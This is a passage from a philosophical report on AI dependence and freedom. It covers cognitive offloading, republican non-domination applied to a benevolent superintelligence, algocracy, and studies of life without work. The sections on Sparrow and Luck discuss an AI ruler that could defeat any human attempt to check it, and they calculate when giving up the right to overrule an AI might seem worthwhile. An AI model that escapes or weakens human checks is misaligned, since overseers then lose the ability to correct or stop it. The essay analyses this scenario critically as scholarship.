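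For the argument to hold, dependence must also spread from one part of life to another. Losing the ability to read a map does not make anyone worse at choosing a husband. If dependence spreads, it probably does so through habit and changed expectations. In The Hastings Center's *Don't Settle for Plastic Flowers*, Nancy Berlinger, a research scholar who commented on a draft of the council's statement, says she is now surprised when a customer service call turns out to involve a human. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used the phrase "plastic flower syndrome" for people who become so used to imitations that the real thing surprises them. Berlinger's example shows how quickly expectations can change, but expecting a machine to answer a service call is very different from letting one choose one's friends.

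### If the answers are good

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of human tasks by itself, and supposes that it acts in humanity's best interests. As it improves, people hand over more decisions, until deciding for themselves seems illogical because they would only do worse. Institutions also come to prefer its decisions and resist human ones. Krook compares humanity's position to that of an adult under conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who cannot make decisions in their own interest.

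Krook assumes that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, but also that deciding for oneself is illogical when an AI would get better results. If the first assumption is true, the second is false, and an AI that truly served people's interests would leave many decisions to them. His story works only if people, or the builders of the AI, act against the interest in autonomy that he puts first. They might well do so, and he thinks people are already too eager to trade liberty for convenience. But then his argument depends on human weakness, as Kant's did, more than on the logic of better results.

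Krook uses the example of the "happy slave" to defend the supreme value of autonomy. Slaveholders in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were content. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. His reply refutes the slaveholders' claim but does not settle the case of someone like Ruth, whom nobody captured and who really does enjoy her pottery class.

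Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises a similar possibility in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks whether people could end up "puppeted" by AI systems that watch their every move and tell them exactly what to do and say. Such people might have a good life in some sense, but without freedom or any pride of accomplishment. He thinks something like this could come about through normal business incentives and deals to which people nominally consent.

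Amodei raises this as a question, alongside AI-invented religions and addiction to AI, and he says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. As a safeguard, he proposes making models that act in their users' long-term interests, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. Such a model would sometimes tell a user to work the problem out alone. A company that earns money from use has a reason to prefer a model that does this less often, so the safeguard has to withstand the business incentives that Amodei gives as a cause of the problem.

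Krook and Amodei describe people who have lost control of their lives, but the literary critic David Bromwich argues that something would be missing even if they kept it. *Do You Want a Human World?* (Bromwich, 2026) distinguishes thinking from solving problems. Two friends can know the same fact, but their thoughts about friendship will differ because each draws on a different life. People can also change their minds without learning anything new. A machine can produce what Bromwich calls a "credible counterfeit" of the decisions he might make from experience by working out what suits people who seem to be like him.

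Suppose a machine always named the choice that its user would have reached after a week of thought. The user would save a week and get the same result, but on Bromwich's account would still have missed the thinking, which might have changed how he or she saw other things later. Better AI would not answer this objection, because it does not depend on any weakness in the machines. The objection also does not show that people will accept a substitute for their own thinking. Bromwich himself reports growing public distrust of AI and opposition to data centres in almost every place that has tested local opinion, although people who oppose a data centre near their homes can still use a chatbot for everyday decisions.

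Pope Leo XIV (2026) makes the religious version of the case in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications. He warns against treating AI as an all-knowing friend or an "oracle" for every kind of advice. He says people who choose to avoid the effort of thinking risk weakening their cognitive, emotional and communication skills, and may become passive consumers of "unthought thoughts". For him, this would mean burying the talents God gave them.

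Pope Leo complains about machines doing people's thinking for them, much as Kant complained about pastors. Both treat handing over one's thinking as a choice that people can refuse. Leo does not want to stop the technology, but he asks companies to be open about how they design their systems, legislators to protect users from emotional attachment to chatbots, and schools to teach pupils how AI works and how to check its sources.

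### Writing, calculators and AI

People have issued such warnings before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who presents the invention of writing to a king. The king replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that they will seem wise without being wise. Parents and teachers later worried that calculators would ruin children's arithmetic. The worry about AI may be another false alarm, since literate societies went on to produce modern science and Plato himself used writing to record the king's complaint.

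The king was partly right, though. Few people can now recite a long epic from memory, and many reach for a phone to work out a tip. *Offloading Ourselves* observes that the dominant Western view has been to accept such losses for what the new medium offers. This history shows that losing a skill can be worthwhile. Books and calculators also weaken some skills, make mistakes and tempt people with convenience, so these traits alone do not make AI a special danger.

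AI can leave its user less to do than writing or a calculator does. Socrates complained that written words cannot answer questions. Readers therefore had to work out for themselves what the author meant, whether it applied to them and whether a rival author was right. A calculator gives the monthly payment on a loan but leaves the borrower to decide whether to take it. A chatbot can recommend the loan, give reasons, answer objections and draft a reply to a husband who is against it. It can also assess its own reasons if the borrower wonders whether they are sound, so people can hand over the checking along with the decision.

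AI can also judge for people in almost every area of life. The person Kant described needed a book, a pastor and a physician, and might have noticed when they disagreed. One chatbot can do the work of all three. Someone who lets AI judge in every field has no obvious place left to practise judging, just as the displaced workers have no higher task to move into.

People may not keep the job of choosing the questions either. An economist writing in Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief* was comforted for a while by the idea that humans would imagine and AI would execute. Then the economist's chatbot began to suggest, unprompted, other questions and different ways of framing the work. When the economist tested it with an imaginary shortage of home care workers in 2027, the chatbot wrote a detailed policy memo with costs and added an unrequested plan for selling the policy politically.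 The economist would like to think that the same insights would have come eventually without the chatbot, but it regularly reached them first.

Even so, AI has more precedent than this suggests. A village pastor in Kant's day also gave his parishioners conclusions, with reasons, on most of the questions that mattered to them, and many of their descendants stopped deferring to pastors. The pastor's limits made this somewhat easier. He was not always available, he knew little about many things, and other pastors contradicted him in print. An adviser that is always available and nearly always right gives people fewer chances to discover that they can manage without it.

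Conversing with an AI could also make people think harder. Socrates preferred conversation to books because a good questioner makes the learner work out the answer, and OpenAI has built a "study mode" for ChatGPT that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The council compares AI to an electric bicycle, which can take a rider further or let the rider coast. A student who wants to understand the French Revolution may choose the guiding questions, but if the essay is due at midnight, the same student has a strong reason to ask for the answer, which the AI will provide.

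## The view that a kind and competent AI ruler would still leave people unfree

Some philosophers think people could still be unfree under an AI that benefited them every day and kept their minds sharp, because the AI would decide how much they did for themselves. An AI that made people think for themselves could answer much of the worry about dependence, but it would not meet this objection. The objection goes further than Kant's and Tocqueville's complaints about guardians who keep people childish, since it applies even to a guardian who doesn't.

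### The slave with a kind master

Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century philosopher, gave the best-known account of "negative" liberty, on which people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Philip Pettit, who helped revive the republican tradition, thinks this account is incomplete. Suppose a slave has a kind master. The law lets the master whip or sell the slave, but he never does, and the slave comes and goes as he likes. The slave has a good deal of freedom on Berlin's account, but Pettit thinks he is unfree because he can do as he likes only while the master lets him.

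The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the example of a slave who studies his master's moods. As he gets better at pleasing the master, the master interferes less, so on Berlin's account the slave becomes freer. Republicans find this absurd. They think the slave becomes freer only if something reduces the master's power, such as a change in the law.

Berlin compared options to doors and thought that a free person needs all of them open, even those the person doesn't want to go through. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them at will. His modern example is an employer who may fire anyone for any reason. Even if the employer is indulgent, the staff depend on that indulgence lasting.

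In Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. "Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled by the person affected, rather than random or unjust. Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. If Bob refuses her a drink tonight, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Republican philosophers think laws can leave citizens free in the same way, if the citizens share control over the lawmakers.

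A court might also have refused to let Paul move to the coast, but on this view he is unfree because he has no independent body to appeal to. If his housing system had let him move, Berlin would count him freer, but Pettit would see little change, because the system could still refuse him next time.

Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination is just another name for being safe from interference. A slave with a kind master has good reason to worry, because the master might die or lose his temper. But if that risk were the whole complaint, a slave whose master was certain to stay kind would have nothing to complain about. Republicans reply that he would still have a master, and that the aim is to reduce the master's power over him rather than to make the master kinder. This dispute has few practical consequences when masters are human, because nobody can be sure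 of their kindness, but it would have many if engineers built an AI ruler whose kindness people could rely on.

### Sparrow and the pets

In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, was cheerful about the same prospect in 2015, saying that people would want to be the family pet. In this report's terms, a pet is both an idler and cattle, because it has no work and its owner decides where it may go.

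In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's theory to this future. He is answering researchers who hope to make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) "friendly" to humanity.

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in human choices.
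3. Nothing would force it to respect people's interests as they see them, because it could defeat any attempt to check it.
4. It would therefore dominate people, even if it were benevolent and never used its power against them.
5. Since people have strong reason to want freedom, they have strong reason not to build it.

Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." He borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", under which free people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to spend their time trying to please it, as dogs try to please their owners.

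One proposal is that a friendly AI would act like a civil service, asking people what they wanted and then carrying it out. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". On this view, rulers must justify themselves in terms citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop them if the justification fails, by overthrowing them as a last resort. An AI that listened only because it wanted to would justify itself to citizens, but they would be unable to stop it if the justification failed.

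Sparrow takes his third premise from other writers on superintelligence and does not defend it. He says he struggles to form an opinion on whether a superintelligent machine is coming, so his conclusion is conditional on one arriving. It also doesn't apply to weaker systems that people can still switch off.

His standard may look too strict, even for a superintelligence. A democracy's army could overpower the citizens, yet few people would call the citizens its slaves. A republican can answer that the soldiers are themselves citizens, who live on taxes, take orders from an elected government and may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this dependence on people, and without it citizens would have only a promise of good behaviour.

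### God and parents

Morgan Luck replied in the same journal with *Freedom, AI and God* (2024). Luck argues that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist. God, as many philosophers conceive of God, is more powerful than any AI, and people could not overthrow such a being or meet it as an equal. Luck expects some readers to find this conclusion hard to accept, and suggests that they give up the idea that people should want to be as free as possible.

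Luck supports this with a story in which a friendly AI helps humanity grow rich and decadent. To protect its luxuries, humanity decides to attack every other civilisation in the galaxy that might build a rival AI. If the AI can never act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life elsewhere. If the AI can act against them, it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates people in it. In Luck's view, people should want "optimal" freedom, the most they can have under a ruler that would interfere only when it was right to. Most people think parents are right to have a similar power over their children.

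The story is about stopping people from harming others, which nearly everyone accepts, so it doesn't support a system that keeps Paul away from the coast for his own good. Parenting is a closer comparison, but children grow up and leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving children legal rights was an improvement because it reduced their parents' arbitrary power, so a good relationship can involve domination without being good because of it. Luck accepts that adults differ from children and isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

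Luck is more persuasive about built-in limits. Sparrow thinks freedom would require an AI that could not act against human interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most people cannot form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

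This reply doesn't address Sparrow's other worry about fixed motives, that the machine's idea of people's interests might differ from their own. If engineers in 1850 had built a kind machine with a fixed idea of women's interests, the one most husbands then held, it might have kept women from voting ever since, for their supposed good. Limits that people could revise would avoid this, but only if people kept the power to revise them.

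### Whether a machine can be a master

A slave depends on what the master wants, and it isn't obvious that an AI wants anything. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argued in "Rule by Automation" (2022) that government by algorithm could reduce domination. According to Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), they gave three reasons: algorithms have no will, so they cannot be masters; they leave less to the discretion of officials; and their decisions don't vary with an official's hunger, mood or pride. A woman who applies for a disability benefit might well prefer a program to an official whose mood could affect the decision.

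Sparks and Jayaram attached the condition that, if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must have some control over the bank's officials. Otherwise the algorithm may simply pass on the will of the people who made it. Hamilton thinks this is already happening with social media and online advertising, where companies can influence what people see and do, and users can do little to hold them to account. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that adverts on the couple's other devices won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid interference, like the slave who studies his master's moods. The comparison is strained, since the man can avoid the trouble with a click. A company that can quietly change what millions of voters read before an election is a better example of a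 power that people cannot check.

Pettit also thinks that only an agent can dominate, though the agent may be a company or a state. If Paul's housing system has no will of its own, his master may be the ministry that runs it, but a system with aims, as Sparrow imagines, can be the master itself. The harder case is a system that has no aims and that nobody controls any longer, like Forster's Machine, or an economy in which firms hand over decisions only because their rivals do. On Pettit's theory, nobody dominates the people who live under such a system, but they aren't free either, because he thinks a person must be able to make a choice before the question of freedom arises. Having no master would hardly help Paul, who would still be stuck inland and would have no ministry to sue.

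### Dismissal and rival systems

If citizens could dismiss and replace an AI, they would have the check that Sparrow thinks essential. Republican theory would then allow AI a large part in government. Pettit wants voters to elect the people with general powers, but wants judges, statisticians and those who set interest rates to be appointed, given a clear task and required to work openly. He thinks elections for such posts would tempt the holders to please particular groups. An AI could set interest rates on similar terms if a parliament could read its reasons and dismiss it.

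Pettit argues that, besides a vote every few years, citizens would need independent courts and media, reliable public information, the freedom to organise and a rule that officials justify their decisions by reasons everyone can recognise as relevant. His "tough-luck test" for the whole arrangement is whether people who lose from a decision have grounds to think that they were unlucky, rather than that whoever decided was hostile or indifferent to them. Paul might accept a refusal as tough luck if it came from a tribunal that he and his neighbours could reform.

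The right to dismiss an AI ruler does little to protect people who can't manage without it. If no one in Ruth's country could run a hospital without the AI, voting it out would close the hospitals. Republican philosophers think domination depends both on how much power the master has and on how badly the other party needs the master.

Rival systems could supply the alternative. If Paul could transfer his flat and his job to another provider within a week, his current provider would have a reason to listen to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some republicans think well-run markets reduce domination, although people who lack basic necessities may have to submit to whoever offers them. Still, a slave who could choose a new master every year would remain a slave. Competition would help Paul most if he could also manage for a while without any provider, and it would not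 help him against a state system with no rival.

### Mill's automatons

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave a reason for concern that doesn't depend on who holds power. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thought it would be "a considerable loss" to exchange even the people of his day for these machines, although he considered those people starved specimens of what human nature could produce.

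The passage is about replacing people, but Ruth is still there after the machines have taken over the work. It shows that Mill valued people for more than what they produce, but not that Ruth is worse off. That depends on the argument leading up to the passage, where Mill held that perception, judgement and even moral preference are exercised only when a person makes a choice, and weaken without use, as muscles do. Someone who lets others choose a plan of life "has no need of any other faculty than the ape-like one of imitation". Mill conceded that such a person might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but he asked what that person's worth as a human being would be.

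Mill had three objections to following custom. The experience behind a custom may be narrow or misread. The custom may be sound but wrong for this particular person. And even if it is sound and suits the person, following it merely because it is the custom develops none of the qualities that make people human. A good AI adviser could meet the first two objections better than any village elder, because it could draw on far more experience and fit its advice to the individual. The third would remain, but it applies most strongly to people who obey without thinking. A woman who asks an AI for the arguments on both sides and then decides is using every faculty that Mill lists.

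Mill also treated the question as one of degree, since he thought it absurd for people to live as if nobody had learned anything before them. His argument therefore doesn't rule out an AI ruler that left people many real choices, but it counts against one that left them only trivial choices, even if they could vote it out and never did. Ruth chooses her friends and her pots, and approves whatever footbridge the planning system designs. Pettit might call her free, but Mill would probably want her to argue about the bridge's design.

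### Decisions nobody can follow

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is about legitimacy, which gives a public body the right to force its decisions on people. An "algocracy" is a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part. Danaher uses the word neutrally and does not mean a machine seizing power.

He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. A court could not justify cruelty to witnesses by pointing to more accurate verdicts, and a respectful procedure that reliably led to disaster would be no better. He therefore argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results improve.

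Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. Staff used to keep all the books together and all the kettles together. Now an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, which wastes less room and speeds up orders. The workers understand the purpose, but they can no longer find a kettle unless the algorithm gives them a route. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could make people similarly dependent on algorithms for public decisions.

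A tax office might use an algorithm to choose whom to audit. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, even if they can't follow every calculation. Telling them that it picks the likeliest cheats is not enough. Trade secrets can prevent this scrutiny, and so can the office's wish to stop people gaming the system. Some algorithms also learn their rules from data in ways that even their programmers cannot explain, and each one may interact with many others. Newer AI systems can give reasons in plain language, which would help if those reasons actually produced the decision.

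People already live under courts and experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Few defendants could explain the rules of evidence, and few patients could check a surgeon's decisions. Danaher answers that this is a compromise that people should improve on if they can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Danaher concedes a good deal here, because if government is legitimate now, it can be legitimate without most citizens understanding most decisions.

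He could give a better reply. A defendant who cannot follow the judge's reasoning can hire a lawyer who can, and a higher court may overturn the verdict. Many people understand the law, and they often disagree. If an AI were far beyond human understanding, people might have no one to hire who could follow its reasoning.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that citizens under a superintelligence might be unable to tell whether it was treating them as equals, even if it was. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. The paper reads Raz as limiting this to cases where people can still assess how well the authority performs. They can sometimes do that without following its reasoning, for example by counting how many of a surgeon's patients survive. They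 can't measure the fairness of prison sentences that way, because people disagree about what fairness requires, so a judge whose reasons no one could follow would be harder to justify than a surgeon.

Danaher doesn't recommend removing the systems, because they can catch tax evaders and cut waste, and with care they might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he finds problems with every way of keeping people involved. Human review fails if no human can understand the system, and if only a few experts can, it gives those experts power. Giving each citizen a personal AI helper raises the question of who builds the helpers, and it may not produce understanding either. When he wrote, top chess players could be at a disadvantage in teams of people and computers because they overruled the machine too often. He ends somewhat pessimistically, suggesting that society may have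 to accept the loss for the sake of the benefits, but should first be sure that it can live with that loss.

### What the gains would have to be worth

Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances be right to agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. Republican philosophers disagree about how to weigh freedom against other goods. Pettit believes that non-domination alone is enough to guide a just state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as one good among several and its relative weight as an open question.

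People can have most of an AI's benefits without giving it unchecked power. In an invented example, an AI health authority would save 10,000 lives a year if nobody could overrule it, and 9,500 if citizens could, because they would sometimes overrule it foolishly. Keeping the right to overrule it would then mean 500 more deaths a year. But the right also offers some protection. If an unchecked authority had a 1% chance each year of making an error that killed 100,000 people before it detected the error, and citizens with the right to overrule it would have stopped the error in time, giving up that right would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year and prevent only 500.

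If the AI is reliable enough, the calculation instead favors giving up the right. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, giving up the right would cause 100 deaths a year on average and prevent 500. A republican who still wanted to keep it would have to argue that living without a master justifies 400 more deaths a year.

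## The view that delegation frees people, and what is known about life without work

Defenders of delegation think people gain more freedom than they lose by handing over chores, paperwork and some of their thinking. A woman who looks after her disabled son might spend 300 hours a year on benefit forms, appeals and calls to the council. If an AI system did most of this and she spent 20 hours checking its work, she would make fewer decisions but have 280 more hours a year to carry out her own plans.

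Rich people have long had this kind of help. A company director with a lawyer, an accountant and a secretary makes fewer decisions about tax and train times than a plumber who works alone, but few people would say the director is less free. In his optimistic 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes AI could extend such help to everyone. He imagines a system that would get people everything the government legally owes them, in a way they can understand, and guide them through confusing rules. Someone who never claimed a benefit because the form ran to 40 pages could then receive it.

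The director knows what the staff are for and can dismiss them, and the argument holds only to the extent that AI users can do the same. The argument also works better for some plans than for others. Someone who wants the tax office to correct a mistake loses nothing if a machine writes the letter, but someone who wants to write a novel loses something if a machine writes it. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) argues that machines can make things too easy even when they only assist, because they weaken the connection between what people do and the good that comes of it.

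### Minds that include their tools

People who use an aid may not be thinking any less. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some of a person's thinking can take place outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the mind takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, most people would call that part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

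Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

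Clark and Chalmers give four features that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he trusts it automatically. He also wrote each entry down because he had accepted it. They consider the first three features crucial but are less sure about the fourth.

A chatbot on a phone can easily have the first two features. The third makes the theory harder to use in defense of AI, because trusting an answer automatically is very close to cognitive surrender. Otto avoids surrender because he judged the information before he wrote it down. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the town should build a bypass may get an opinion they have never considered. Without the fourth condition, a heavy user might count as holding that opinion before asking, which is hard to accept. The theory therefore gives good support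 to an AI that stores and retrieves its user's own conclusions, but much less to one that supplies new ones.

Many uses of AI fall between these cases. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for creative work that a person and an AI produce together, which is neither wholly directed from within nor simply an extension of the person. A songwriter who rejects nine suggested lines and rewrites the tenth is doing something like this. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes how an AI's answer may lead a student to reframe a problem or reconsider an assumption, and so to think more than before.

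The professional Go players who found new strategies against a program are a real example. Scientific American reports that researchers examined 5.8 million moves, using a second program to rate each one by simulating 10,000 continuations. They also marked the point in each game where a player made a previously unrecorded move. Players made better decisions after AI surpassed them. Unlike a person asking for tax advice, however, they still had to make every decision themselves during a match.

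If an aid is part of someone's mind, it matters more who controls it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. A thief who took Otto's notebook would also take some of his beliefs. By the same reasoning, a company that changed the opinions in its chatbot's answers overnight would alter the minds of its most dependent users, and few of them would notice.

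### Keynes and the problem of leisure

AI might leave people with far more than 280 free hours a year. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off within a century, and that the struggle to make a living might be nearly over. He thought they would then face humanity's "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

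Keynes was optimistic about life without work in the long run but dreaded the transition, because evolution and upbringing had prepared people to strive rather than to enjoy themselves. He expected something like a general nervous breakdown, and thought it had already begun among well-off wives who no longer needed to cook and clean but had found nothing they liked better. He called the idle rich an "advance guard" because they already lived without work, and thought most of them had failed disastrously at it. As a remedy, he suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

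The century is nearly over, and he was broadly right about wealth but wrong about hours. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and most of the gains in productivity since then have gone to the well-off. So no rich country has tested his prediction about leisure. Cowen says in *Human life in a post AGI world* that AI has made him busier, although he doesn't have to work as hard. He expects people to have more leisure eventually, but thinks that for the foreseeable future their problem will be exhaustion from too much meaning in their lives, not a lack of it.

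### Games, projects and usefulness

Danaher, who worried about government by algorithm, is much more optimistic about the loss of jobs. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that work, meaning anything people do for pay, is bad for most people most of the time, including many who enjoy it. Taking a job usually makes sense for each person, but the result is a system in which employers have arbitrary power over staff, jobs are insecure and people spend much of their free time staying employable. For republicans, ending paid work could therefore remove one source of arbitrary power.

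But automation good enough to end paid work would probably also do most scientific research and relieve most suffering, things people might have hoped to do with their freedom. Danaher once thought people could keep up by merging with technology. He came to doubt that this was practical, and feared that if it worked it would draw people back into work.

Danaher's preferred answer is games. He uses the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as an activity in which people accept rules that make a goal harder to reach, simply because they want to play by those rules. Golfers, for example, use clubs to get the ball to the hole when they could carry it there. Danaher adds that games serve no higher purpose but produce real skills, friendships and disappointments. He also thinks people could practise crafts better without economic pressure, as a cabinetmaker with no customers could spend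 a year on one drawer.

*Work, Play, Reality*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, questions the assumption that people value games mainly for achievement rather than for the play itself. If they mainly value the play, games may be a poor replacement for the achievements people lose along with their jobs. In the Farsight interview *Why We Shouldn't Wish Work Away*, the philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty objects that work also binds communities together. Danaher himself conceded, in a post published by the think tank IEET, that opponents of work are better at explaining why work is bad than why life without it would be good.

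Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a more extreme case, in which human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's review (2024), Bostrom considers the loss of jobs, which he calls "shallow redundancy", the easier problem. He proposes a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Under "deep redundancy", even private efforts would be pointless as means to an end, because tiny machines could exercise people's muscles while they slept and brain editing could teach them Italian without lessons.

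Bostrom thinks such lives could still be very good. They could contain intense pleasure and beauty, and AI could set people hard tasks that used all their abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose". Hikers already walk up mountains that have a cable car, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of climbing Everest, which people could still do for the excitement even if a machine could put them on the summit.

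Whether such lives would also have meaning depends on what meaning requires. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, it requires people to direct themselves towards the good in a way that produces something of value, which they could not do in Bostrom's utopia. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good would not be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but criticizes Bostrom for not defending his theory against its rivals or saying how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

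Amodei argues from everyday experience. He enjoys swimming, playing video games and trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and it hardly matters to him that other people are much better at these things. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a difficult project that an AI could do better. He is right that few people need to be the best in the world at something. But most nurses, for example, are needed by their patients without being the best, and they might be unhappy if they were no longer needed. In his 2026 essay, Amodei accepts that society would have to separate self-worth from economic value and might handle the change badly.

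### The unemployed of Marienthal

Many people suspect that without work they would watch television and go to bed late. The best-known evidence for this comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929. According to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*, a research team from Vienna worked there from November 1931 to May 1932. Migrant Knowledge (2020) reports that the team collected records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80, and meal records from 40 families.

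The villagers did less even though they had plenty of time. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found in *Marienthal* (1933) that loans from the workers' library fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and had recently added books. Between 1927 and 1931, the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members and the singing club lost 62%, although both had cut their fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. Weeds covered the paths of the park. The cremation society, by contrast, grew by 19%, because it spared families the cost of a funeral. In a later summary, the psychologist Oeser noted that 88 out of 100 men carried no watch.

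Many of the researchers were socialists, and Clavey (2019) argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins. The researchers' politics could have influenced the findings in either direction. Those who believed in meaningful work may have been quick to see harm in idleness. But many Marxists expected mass unemployment to cause revolt, and the team reported resignation instead.

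A larger problem is that the villagers were very poor. Three-quarters of the families depended on unemployment payments, and their income averaged about a quarter of normal wages. One boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. Jahoda and colleagues found that the poorer families were, the worse they coped. After adjustment for family size, "unbroken" families had about 34 schillings a month, while those in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25. This doesn't show that money made the whole difference, because relief payments ran out after a time, so some of the poorest families may also have been out of work the longest.

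Comparing the women of Marienthal with the men roughly separates the effects of activity from those of income. The women had also lost their factory jobs and were just as poor, but running their households filled the day. When researchers secretly timed people on the main street, the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. Having something necessary to do seems to have helped, though the women may also have felt less shame about being at home. After a return visit in 1933, Jahoda concluded that only work of some kind could counter the resignation.

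### Lotteries, a basic income and retirement

Lottery winners show what happens when people gain money without losing their jobs. In 2017 the economists David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues compared Swedish players who had won prizes of different sizes by chance. For every $100,000 they won, winners earned only about $1,100 less a year before tax. In 2020 Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini reported a survey of players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Large prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, but had much smaller effects on their happiness and mental health. Neither result suggests that unearned money ruins people, but most winners chose to keep working.

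OpenResearch, a nonprofit with funding from OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In 2024 Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and that the share of them in the labour market was 2 percentage points lower. The recipients spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else. Their stress fell at first, but the improvement did not last. They did not become idle, but they could not have lived on $12,000 a year for long and knew that the payments would end.

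Retirement is closer to a life without work, because retired people usually stop working altogether and have an income for life. Researchers disagree about whether it dulls the mind. In 2010 Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared people in their early sixties in the United States, England and eleven other European countries. People did worse at remembering lists of words in countries where pension rules encouraged early retirement, but those countries differ in many other ways, such as schooling. A 2018 study by Baowen Xue and colleagues avoided that problem by following 3,433 British civil servants for up to 14 years before and after they retired. Their memory for words declined 38% faster after retirement, but the researchers found no such change in reasoning or verbal fluency. In 2012 Norma Coe and colleagues found no clear harm from retirement to American office workers and a possible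 benefit to manual workers.

A job provides income, status and something to do, and each group lost or kept a different combination of these.

| Group | Income | Status | Daily activity | Who else stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in Marienthal | Fell to about a quarter of wages | Lost | Mostly lost | Most of the village |
| Women in Marienthal who had worked in the factory | Fell to about a quarter of wages | Partly kept | Housework continued | Most of the village |
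| Swedish lottery winners | Rose | Kept | Most kept their jobs | Hardly anyone |
| People on the $1,000 payments | Rose for three years | Kept | Slightly less paid work | Hardly anyone |
| Retired people | Often lower, but secure | Mostly kept | Paid work stopped | Most people their age |

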